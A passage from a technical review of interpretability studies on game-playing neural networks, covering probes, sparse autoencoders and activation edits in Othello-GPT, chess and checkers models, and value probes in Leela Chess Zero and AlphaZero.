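where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how active the feature is. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activation, so only a few features are active at a time. Cao and colleagues describe the goal as a one-to-one match between features and interpretable concepts. For Othello, one might hope for a feature that means "C4 is mine".

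An early attempt in 2024 found few such features. Linear probes did well at identifying 180 of the 192 combinations of square and label, but only 9 of the autoencoder's 1,024 features did, and all 9 were for empty squares. Changes to the training raised the count to 33. The network was weak, predicting illegal moves about 5% of the time, but another group reported very similar results with the original Othello-GPT.

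*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* points out that this test requires a single feature to be active almost always when a square has a given label and almost never otherwise. Suppose one feature is active exactly when D5 and E5 are both mine, and another exactly when D5 is mine and E5 isn't. Neither passes the test for "D5 is mine" because each misses many of the boards where that is true, even though the two features together identify it perfectly.

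Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used two scores. Coverage takes the single best feature for each disc colour on each square and averages their F1 scores. Reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find features that are right about a square at least 95% of the time when they are active. It then predicts boards from new games by combining what all the active features imply. These are the best results for Othello-GPT after the sixth layer:

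| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the autoencoder's features contain most of the board, but individual features seldom represent a single square. The comparison with the untrained network shows that this information comes from training. The features come from unlabelled activations, but reconstructing the board still uses labels to work out what each feature means.

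An autoencoder might learn features for groups of discs even if the network encodes every square separately, because the autoencoder's penalty favours having fewer active features. With 40 discs on the board, one feature per disc would mean 40 active features, while features for common groups could describe the same board with fewer. The group features therefore don't establish that the network itself works with groups, as it would if it used local rules about lines.

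*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also compares autoencoders with linear probes. It reports that features in early layers capture fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while features in deeper layers reflect changes to the discs. It argues that autoencoders reveal features more robustly and separate them better, while linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. This is compatible with the probes' higher reconstruction score, since probes are trained to classify squares.

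### Why encode discs that don't affect the next move?

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move, and the colour of some discs doesn't affect which moves are legal next. After the seven-move opening above, for example, white is to play and would have the same legal moves if the black disc on A4 were white. The network could ignore that disc's colour at this point, but the colour may matter later, when black could use the disc to enclose a line of white discs.

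Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigated why training leads the model to encode such discs. Training can shape the activations at a given position for three reasons: the activations help predict the next move, later positions use them through attention, and all positions share the same weights, so a computation that is useful elsewhere in the game also runs at this position.

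Rofin and colleagues trained a network "myopically", meaning that training no longer adjusted what earlier positions computed to improve later predictions. Attention could still read from those earlier positions. Linear probes recovered the board much less accurately from this network than from one with ordinary training. This fits the argument about depth, because if the network can't replay the game, later positions depend on useful partial results from earlier ones, and myopic training doesn't directly reward computing them. However, the myopic network's training was also less stable and it never predicted moves as well, so the less accurate board recovery may partly reflect poorer learning in general.

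A second analysis avoids this problem by using only ordinary training. Rofin and colleagues repeated a training run exactly and estimated how much each kind of training signal pushed the network towards its final encoding of each disc. They separated discs whose colour affected the current legal moves from those whose colour didn't. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive values mean the signal helped produce the encoding.

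| Source of the training signal | Disc affects legal moves | Disc doesn't affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later positions that read this one | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Predicting the next move had no clear influence on how the network represented discs that don't affect that move. Later positions influenced these representations, and shared weights influenced them more. Probes also recovered these discs less accurately than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The network had only six layers, and Rofin and colleagues trained it once and measured these influences on just the 16 central squares, so their relative sizes could well differ in Othello-GPT.

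## How does Othello-GPT arrive at legal moves?

Training rewards Othello-GPT for predicting legal moves, and the encoded board matters only as a means of predicting them. We could easily probe for legal moves too, with a yes-or-no label for each of the 60 playable squares. But we would learn almost nothing from a high score on the last layer, because the network's output layer already works as a linear probe for legal moves.

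Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the log-probabilities form two clusters, with legal moves near −2 and illegal moves near −11. A move's log-probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every square,

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

so the scores of legal and illegal moves are also about 9 apart. If $N$ moves are legal, a legal move scores $9(1 - N/60)$ above the average of all 60 scores, and an illegal one scores $9N/60$ below it. A probe could subtract the average and call a move legal if the result is above 3. It would be right whenever fewer than 40 moves are legal, which in practice is always. Apart from a rescaling just before the output layer, all of this takes only weighted sums of the activations.

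A legal-move probe on the last layer would only recover information already in the network's predictions. Garg found that the top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of about 59,000 positions. The figure was 98.67% for positions after a pass, which the move list doesn't mark. Probing earlier layers is more informative, because training doesn't require legal moves to be readable from them.

### Reading predictions from earlier layers

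The logit lens applies the trained output layer to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. Nanda and colleagues used it to measure how often the top-ranked move would be illegal. The table shows their error rates next to the accuracy of their probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". As before, their first probe score is assumed to belong to the first layer's output.

| After layer | Logit-lens error | Share of the previous layer's error | Board squares correct (%) |
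|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | – | 90.9 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.71 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.74 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.71 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.62 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.31 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.27 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 99.5 |

The same output layer had an error rate of 0.856 on an untrained network, so the first layer already does much better than chance. It may not need the board state to do this. The one-layer network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, apparently without using the board state it encoded. Finding one legal move is also much easier than finding all of them.

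Othello-GPT's first layer scores 78.5%, lower than that one-layer network, probably partly because of the logit lens. Training fits the output layer to the eighth layer's activations, so the lens can miss information that an earlier layer encodes in other directions. The lens's error rates may therefore understate how much information the early layers hold about legal moves.

Each layer from the second to the fifth removes between a quarter and two-fifths of the remaining errors, while the sixth, seventh and eighth each remove about 70% or more. This increase comes just after the board probes reach 99% accuracy, as we'd expect if the later layers work out legal moves from a nearly complete board. But it could also come partly from the logit lens, which should work better on activations closer to the output.

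### Neurons that recognise a legal move

Chawla and colleagues describe the rules of a game with two functions. An update rule turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule turns a board into a set of legal moves. The usual account is that Othello-GPT first computes the board and then does something equivalent to applying the validation rule. Individual neurons seem to do parts of that second step.

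Nanda found a neuron in the sixth layer that responds when C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the current player's. These conditions make C1 a legal move, since a disc there would enclose the one on D2. The neuron responds to a white disc on D2 and a black one on E3 when black is to play, and to the opposite colours when white is to play. This pattern first led Nanda to the relative encoding, in which discs are "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

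A linear board encoding makes such a neuron easy to build. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and outputs roughly zero if the result is well below zero. Suppose that $e$, $y$ and $m$ are each 1 if C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$e + y + m - 2.5$$

is positive only if all three conditions hold. The real weights are not this tidy, but the principle is the same. The neuron's output can then raise the score for C1.

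Adding up the outputs of such neurons would give a move a higher score if it encloses discs along two lines instead of one. The ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so something has to even out the scores, and this may be the last layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* leaves that layer out of some tests because it seems to clean up the final output, and Nanda found a case in which the layer's MLP lowered a move's score.

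The decision trees in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* suggest that neurons like Nanda's are common. In the sixth layer, they predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an $R^2$ above 0.7. A good fit shows only that a neuron's activity matches a rule, so the researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the predicted moves:

1. For each playable square, they chose two lines of three squares, either of which would make a move there legal. One was diagonal and the other ran along a row or column.
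2. They randomly made one line the target and the other the control.
3. They used the trees to find neurons that respond to the target line, and set those neurons' activations to zero.
4. In 500 test games, they measured how far the move's probability fell when only the target line was present and when only the control line was.

If the trees are right, the move should lose much more probability when it depends on the target line than when it doesn't. The results were weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, so the table also gives the averages without those squares.

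| Effect on the move's probability | All squares, target | All squares, control | Without the 12, target | Without the 12, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect depends on the line, but the strength of this dependence varies with the measure. The paper's abstract reports a 5–10 times stronger effect on the target pattern, which is consistent with the results for the stricter cut-offs when the 12 central squares are excluded. The average drop in probability is only about twice as large for the target pattern.

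Most of the affected moves still ranked above every illegal move. In one example, a legal move's score fell from 8.56 to 4.05, still above the illegal moves, which scored about 2.19. The researchers conclude that the network must have other ways to predict these moves, which their trees don't capture.

Some of this could also be because other components compensate for the silenced neurons. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy. When Nanda altered activations inside the network, the last MLP lowered the affected move's score by less than it normally did. Silencing a few neurons may therefore understate how much they usually contribute.

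### When the moves come before the board

If Othello-GPT always worked out legal moves from a complete board, the board should be correct no later than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing, for each position, the earliest layer at which their probes labelled all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the logit lens gave the full set of legal moves. They counted the set as full if, in a position with $N$ legal moves, the $N$ top-ranked moves were all legal.

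From about move 30, the full set of legal moves was often correct in an earlier layer than the full board was, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In the first few moves, both were sometimes correct in the first layer, possibly because there are few enough openings to memorise.

Requiring all 64 labels to be correct makes the board seem to be computed late in the network. A probe that gets 99.6% of squares right would get only about 77% of boards entirely right if its errors were independent ($0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$), and a mistake in a distant corner may not affect any legal move. So Nanda and colleagues tried two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only the squares that make the legal moves legal. After black's first move, for example, white's three legal moves depend on the four discs in the centre, but not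 on the disc that black has just placed.

Late in the game, the legal moves still often came first under both standards. The second standard slightly favours the two-step account, because a network that relied on the board would also need the squares that make other moves illegal. The logit lens probably favours that account too, since it may fail to detect legal moves in early layers.

However, the legal moves also get easier to guess as the board fills up. After 30 moves, 30 squares are empty. If 10 of them are legal, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 squares, so a random guess would almost never be right. After 56 moves, only four squares are empty. If three are legal, a random guess is right one time in four, and if all four are legal, there is only one possible guess. The first layer's attention heads already identify the empty squares, so the network may need very little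 else at that stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it could combine this information with simple features, such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by the player's own discs.

The network does not stop using the board, though. Nanda and colleagues edited the encoded board in 1,000 positions after move 30, and the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, which means that the predicted moves matched the edited board perfectly in at least 94% of the tests. They propose two explanations:

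- The network contains several parallel circuits for predicting legal moves, and only some of them use the board.
- The network makes a first guess with simple methods in its early layers, and later layers use the board to refine it.

Single-layer edits in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* had more effect early in the game than late. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu suggest that the network may rely only on "surface statistics" in late games. "Only" is too strong, because Nanda and colleagues' endgame edits succeeded. However, they repeated those edits across layers, which may have overridden a process that doesn't use the board. Both results would make sense if the board has some influence throughout the game but other processes become more influential towards the end. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the single-layer test used just 50 games and compared whole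 sets of scores instead of counting illegal moves.

A second copy of the board, encoded in directions a first probe missed, could provide another route. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such a copy after the sixth layer. The researchers trained a probe for each square, removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the board representation is unique.

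This collapse is surprisingly complete. A probe that always answers "empty" should score close to half, unless the researchers weighted the three labels equally. Legal moves are also largely readable from this layer, and a move is legal only on an empty square, so a new probe should still have had some information about which squares were empty. The result is evidence against a second linear copy of the board, but the model could still find legal moves using simpler features, and the test did not measure what happened to the predicted moves.

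A successful board probe identifies a quantity that Othello-GPT uses, but not the whole mechanism by which it finds legal moves. For the first half of the game, the two-step account, in which the network computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, fits the evidence well. After that, the legal moves are often available before the board is, and nobody has measured how much of the final prediction depends on the board and how much on another route. Averaging a probe's accuracy over whole games obscures this change.

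### Probing for broken rules

A probe can also test whether the network distinguishes legal from illegal moves after a player makes them. The training games contain no illegal moves, so the network isn't directly trained to make this distinction, and a successful probe would show more than how well the network performs its training task.

Cao and colleagues tested this with their linear probes for moves onto occupied squares, moves that flank no opposing discs and moves out of turn. They took positions from randomly generated legal games and replaced the last move with an illegal one of each kind. The versions differed only in that move, so a probe could not use the move number or the earlier moves as a shortcut. Each probe read the activations at the last move, after the sixth layer.

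The probe for telling illegal moves from legal ones reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

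Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest for this second probe to classify, even though they are the easiest to spot in the move list, where the same square appears twice. The network may process them much like legal moves, because they can still flank a line of opposing discs. Unlike legal moves, moves that flank nothing flip no discs, and flips are easy to decode from Othello-GPT. The probes may therefore be detecting missing flips, in which case the network wouldn't need a separate representation of legality.

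Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the distance between the activations at consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the activation vector at move $t$. They compared each distance with the average and spread for the same move number in legal games. The detector's score is high when the steps from move $t$ onwards are unusually short compared with those just before it, with four steps on each side.

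The detector reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the network's own activations. It did better on moves that flanked nothing (about 0.76) than on moves onto occupied squares (about 0.60). Measuring distances between a sparse autoencoder's features raised the overall AUROC to 0.75 for the best of eight designs. Cao and colleagues picked the best design using the same 500 games on which they reported its score, so 0.75 may be slightly too high.

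It isn't clear why an illegal move should make the steps shorter. In the relative encoding, only the discs that don't flip change their labels, so a move that flips nothing changes more labels than usual. If anything, that should make the step longer.

The test setup may contribute to the effect. After inserting an illegal move, Cao and colleagues kept the rest of the original game, so the later moves were made for a different board and some may be illegal too. Since the detector uses three moves after the one it is classifying, it may be responding to a run of odd moves rather than to a single illegal move.

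The detector would also be of little use for catching the network's own mistakes. When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 885 were legal throughout, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. At their chosen cut-off for the raw activations, the detector flagged 37% of legal moves as violations, so it would raise more than 180 false alarms for every illegal move it caught.

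Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work. They suggest pushing the activations towards each kind of violation, but it is unclear how the network should respond. The effect of editing the encoded board can be predicted, because the rules determine which moves are legal on the new board. But the rules don't specify how a game continues after an illegal move, and the training games contain no examples, so a causal test would first need a hypothesis about how the network uses information about violations.

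## Do the findings hold for chess models trained on game records?

Othello-GPT's best results come from the version trained on random games, and probes recovered the board less accurately from the version trained on championship games. If networks learned to track a board only from random data, the result would matter little for models trained on human writing. Chess allows a better test because it has many more human games to train on.

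Chess also changes what a probe has to find. Each square has 13 possible labels, 12 kinds of piece or empty, instead of Othello's three. Most moves change only two squares, and no move flips distant pieces as in Othello, but every move empties a square, which never happens in Othello. Players choose moves for a reason, so a network trained on their games has to predict what a person would play as well as what the rules allow.

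The notation causes a further difficulty. In Othello-GPT's input, each token is a complete move. Chess records usually spread a move over several tokens, and halfway through one the board is undefined: the text may have named the piece that is moving but not where it will land. Researchers therefore have to decide where in the text to look for the board. (This doesn't arise for networks like AlphaZero, which receive the board directly.)

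### Testing the board without a probe

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) prompted a network with half-finished moves. They wrote games in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, which gives a move as its starting square followed by its ending square, with one token per square. If the input is a game followed by a single starting square, the network's next token predicts where that piece will go.

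After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network is given these moves followed by f1 and predicts g1, it has probably misidentified the piece on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably missed the white pawn there.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on up to 200,000 games and tested them on 1,000 positions from later in the game, leaving out pawn moves. With the largest training set, the model's top prediction for the piece that actually moved next was legal 97.7% of the time, and its top prediction for another piece that could have moved was legal 91.9% of the time. With 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%.

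These tests don't use a probe, so no separate classifier might be computing part of the answer, and the information clearly affects the output. But each test covers only a small part of the board. To move a bishop one square legally, for example, a network needs information about the piece's type and whether the next square is blocked.

A second test measured whether the network could locate pieces. During training, the researchers randomly inserted a letter for the piece type before some moves. They then gave the network a game without these letters, followed by, for example, N for knight, and checked whether it named the square of a knight that could move. With the largest training set, it named a correct square 100.0% of the time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% for other types. Because the inserted letters directly trained the network to link piece types with squares, this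 result shows that a network can learn to report where pieces are, but not that it would track them if trained on moves alone. The 97.7% in the first test is better evidence of such tracking because it comes from a network trained without the letters.

### Linear probes on a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) applied the Othello methods more directly. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. One network had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The games were written in PGN (Portable Game Notation), as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and each character was a separate token.

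PGN usually leaves out a piece's starting square, so after Nf3 the network has to infer that g1 is empty from which knight could have reached f3. The two networks nevertheless produced legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Karvonen also checked 100 games that the model played, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

The probes read the activations at the full stop before White's move and at the space before Black's, where the previous move is complete. On 10,000 held-out games, the best linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. Probes on untrained networks of the same designs scored 74.7% and 75.0%. Those baselines are high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The gap was wider in F1 scores for single piece types, which were at least 0.97 for the trained networks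 and between about 0.47 and 0.68 for the untrained ones.

With the untrained score as the floor, the 16-layer probe recovers

$$U = \frac{0.996 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} \approx 0.98$$

of the headroom. Garg's work on Othello suggests using a stricter floor. In chess, one could simply assume that each square still holds the last piece that landed there. This rule would handle ordinary captures correctly and fail mainly on squares that a piece had since left. Without a score for such a rule, we can't tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from tracking departures.

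The evidence for a relative encoding is also less direct than in Othello. Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. On White's turns "mine" always means white, so these probes could succeed whether the network encoded pieces as mine and yours or as white and black. An earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), provides better evidence. A linear probe for white and black pieces reached only 86% when trained on both players' turns, compared with 99.2% for probes trained on one player's turns. The directions that encode a piece must therefore depend on whose turn it is, as they would in a relative encoding. Training one probe on both players' turns with "mine" and "yours" labels would test this directly.

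Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find some evidence that the 8-layer chess network represents positions relative to the player to move. Most of the features they could interpret responded to conditions such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned".

In Othello, a board probe's accuracy depended mainly on how many layers came before it, but this did not hold in chess. Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6 of the 8-layer chess network, but did not reach similar accuracy in the 16-layer network until layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the deeper network computes many things in parallel, instead of working out the board as early as possible and then planning.

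### Removing a piece

To test whether the networks use the encoded board, Karvonen edited it in 5,000 positions:

1. Sample a move from the network, such as a white pawn moving from c2 to c3.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the text unchanged.
3. Sample five moves from the edited network and check whether they are legal on a board without that pawn.

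The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal on each board.

| Network | Original board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Without an edit, about 41% of the network's moves are legal on the altered board because it sometimes moves a piece other than the deleted pawn. The edits more than double this figure, but the test is easier to pass than the Othello one, which used the complete set of legal moves. The chess network could score well just by not moving the deleted pawn, without treating c2 as empty.

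The results for the original board help to rule this out. For the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal without the piece but only 85.4% with it, so at least 6.6% were legal only after its removal. For the 8-layer network, the figure is at least 8.6%. One such move would be a queen going from d3 to c2, which the pawn would have blocked. So the networks treated the square as empty at least some of the time.

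The edits also had side effects. In the c2 example, the probes located the other pawns less clearly after the edit. Searching for the best edit strength in each position raised the success rate to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because the search kept whichever strength gave legal moves.

As in Othello, edits worked best in the middle of the network. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the success rate rose from 7.7% in the first layer to 85.5% in the fifth, then fell to 42.5% in the last, almost the same as with no edit. Editing the first layer was far worse than no edit, perhaps because a single-layer edit has to be strong and so disrupts everything computed afterwards.

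### The players' skill

Human games also reflect the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A strong player and a beginner may choose different moves in the same position, so a network would predict moves better if it estimated how good the players are. Karvonen tested for such estimates using the players' Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%.

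A linear probe for White's rating, trained on turns 25 to 35, had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Even a poor probe can have a small error here because the ratings vary so little. Most of the games involved ratings between 1550 and 1900, and for those, always guessing 1725 would never be wrong by more than 175 points.

Karvonen therefore switched to classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. Probes on the trained 16-layer and 8-layer networks were right 90.5% and 88.6% of the time, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained ones. The difference is clearer, but the task excludes players between those ratings, so it doesn't show whether the networks could tell a 1700 player from an 1800 one. The probe may also have detected things that go along with skill, such as how many pieces a player has lost, much as Baldwin's probe for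 a player's favourite corner in Othello could rely largely on the discs.

To see whether skill affected the predicted moves, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated around 1300. The table shows the percentage score over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

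| Starting position | Network | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 layers | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Standard | 16 layers | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 8 layers | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| After 20 random moves | 16 layers | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The falls in performance are weak evidence by themselves, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. However, the weakened network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The improvements are harder to explain as damage. They were small in games from the standard starting position, possibly because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the networks' own level.

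In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the skill vector made the 16-layer network's score 2.6 times as high. Karvonen suggests that the network had been predicting weak players' moves because the random opening resembled their games. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation.

The skill probe's own direction also improved play after random openings, to 24.7% for the 8-layer network and 42.2% for the 16-layer one. A linear probe can therefore find a usable direction for a hidden variable, even though Baldwin's attempts to edit the favourite corner mostly failed.

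### What an 88% success rate measures

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the piece-removal test with a different notation and a stricter control. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. Then they removed the piece on the network's most likely next square and measured how much probability it gave to legal moves on the new board $B$:

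$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on that board.

With linear-probe edits, the network gave an average of 0.888 of its probability to moves that were legal on the new board, compared with 0.410 without any edit. The edits therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between 0.410 and 1. The paper's abstract describes the result as an 88% success rate, but the figure is an average share of probability, not the share of edits that worked perfectly.

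Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits, a control that the Othello edits lacked. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with random vectors but only 0.05% of the time with probe edits, so the effect depends on the edit's direction, not just its size.

In one example, the researchers rearranged pawns instead of deleting a piece. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. They then edited the encoded board to match e2e4 e7e5, where a black pawn on e5 blocks White's e4 pawn, which also has nothing to capture. After the edit, the network gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn.

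Edits based on sparse autoencoders left about 41% of the probability on legal moves, barely more than with no edit, so they had almost no effect. Davis and colleagues tried two methods, one using a probe trained on the autoencoder's features and the other using the average difference in features with and without a piece. They suggest that both failed because an autoencoder learns whatever combinations best reconstruct the activations, and these needn't match single pieces on single squares.

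The problem may lie partly in these particular autoencoders. Probes on their features usually classified the board worse than a linear probe given only the network's initial token and position vectors. Karvonen and colleagues had more success with the 8-layer chess network. Features from their best autoencoder reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for a linear probe and 0.01 for an autoencoder on an untrained network. They did not test edits, so a better autoencoder might still allow some control over the board.

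Davis and colleagues also compared activations from different move orders that led to the same board. These were more similar to each other than activations from randomly chosen positions were, and the gap generally grew with depth. They take this as evidence that the network encodes the position independently of how the players reached it. However, games that reach the same board often share most of their moves, which could make their activations similar anyway. A stricter comparison would use move lists that are just as similar but lead to different boards.

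### Checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained similar networks on 22,607 human games of checkers and on 16 million random ones. Their linear probes labelled each of the 32 squares in use as mine, yours or empty. The best accuracy was 86.6% for human games and 87.2% for random games, compared with 75.7% for an untrained network. The best probes still mislabelled about four squares per board, a much weaker result than in chess or Othello.

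Probes decoded the board about equally well from both networks, but the networks' play was not equally legal. The one trained on human games eventually generated only legal games, while the one trained on random games produced very few legal moves.

Memorisation may explain some of this. Training ran for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences each. If a sequence held about one game, the network trained on human games would have processed each game more than 2,500 times, while the one trained on random games would have processed each only about four times. The human-game network could then have generated legal games by copying its training data. Joshi and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not edit the encoded board, so we don't know whether either network used it.

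### Which Othello findings carry over

Two central findings carry over well to chess. Linear probes can read the board from a network trained only on moves, and editing the network's representation of the board changes which moves it predicts. Both findings held for networks trained on human games, which suggests that the weaker results for championship Othello came at least partly from the small training set. There is some support for the relative encoding in chess, but the tests are less direct than in Othello.

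Much less is known about how chess networks compute the board. Mei proposes an algorithm for a network trained on PGN games in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, and describes the mechanism as previously unknown. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024) traces how information moves through the network that Toshniwal and colleagues built, but deliberately does not examine board state.

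None of these chess studies replaced the whole encoded board, edited whose turn it is, or checked whether legal moves become readable before the board does. The last check would be especially useful because in Othello it revealed a second way the network computes legal moves late in the game. The board probes and piece-removal tests also mostly used positions from ordinary play rather than adversarial move sequences, which are chosen to make a network fail.

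## Do probes for position value reveal how a network evaluates?

For a given pair of players, the value of a position is the expected result for the side to move:

$$v = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

This runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, which is also the range of AlphaZero's value output.

Chess engines usually give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +300 is about as good as being three pawns ahead. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out, such a score is not a probability, though engines often convert it to an expected score with a roughly logistic curve. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, use the formula of the chess site Lichess,

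$$WR(cp) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,cp}},$$

which turns +300 into a 75% chance of winning. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put the chance at over 99% for the same score from Stockfish. The two figures presumably assume different players, since people throw away won games far more often than engines do.

A network that learns from its own games learns what positions are worth when it plays them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type. Its network is a transformer with one output for moves and another, the value head, for the chances of a win, draw or loss. They collected puzzles with a single clearly winning line, including 8,648 that an intermediate layer would solve but the complete network gets wrong. The table gives the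 value head's average output in per cent.

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gets them wrong | 21.6 | 42.1 | 36.3 | 75.6 |
| Network solves them | 63.0 | 21.6 | 15.4 | 88.6 |

The first row looks like a bad misjudgement of winning positions. But if the network picks move $m$ with probability $\pi(m \mid s)$ in position $s$, the value of $s$ should satisfy

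$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m),$$

where $s \to m$ is the position after the move, judged for the same player. The network gave the right move a probability of only 16.9% on average in these puzzles. Averaging the win chances after every move, weighted in this way, gives 23.0%, close to the 21.6% in the table. So the value head predicts fairly well how often the network would win by picking moves with its own probabilities.

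A probe should therefore find the position's value in the layers just before the value head. The more interesting question is which quantities the network computes to arrive at that value, and whether they resemble the material, threats and king safety that people consider.

Othello-GPT would be a good check on value probes because its training on random legal games doesn't reward estimating value, but no published study seems to include this test. The probes in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, for example, target the 64 squares. A value probe on Othello-GPT would probably still beat guessing by reading the disc count from the encoded board. To show that the network evaluates positions, the probe would have to beat a regression that predicts the same values directly from the true board.

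### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, unlike the transformers in most of this research. Each of its 20 blocks applies small filters that combine a square with its immediate neighbours, so information takes several blocks to cross the board. Each block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all.

As targets, McGrath and colleagues used the separate terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, its total score, and 116 features of their own, such as forks and pins. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, each block and many saved stages of training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For a continuous concept $c$ and activations $z$, the probe minimises

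$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|\right),$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. Besides the raw-input baseline, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers.

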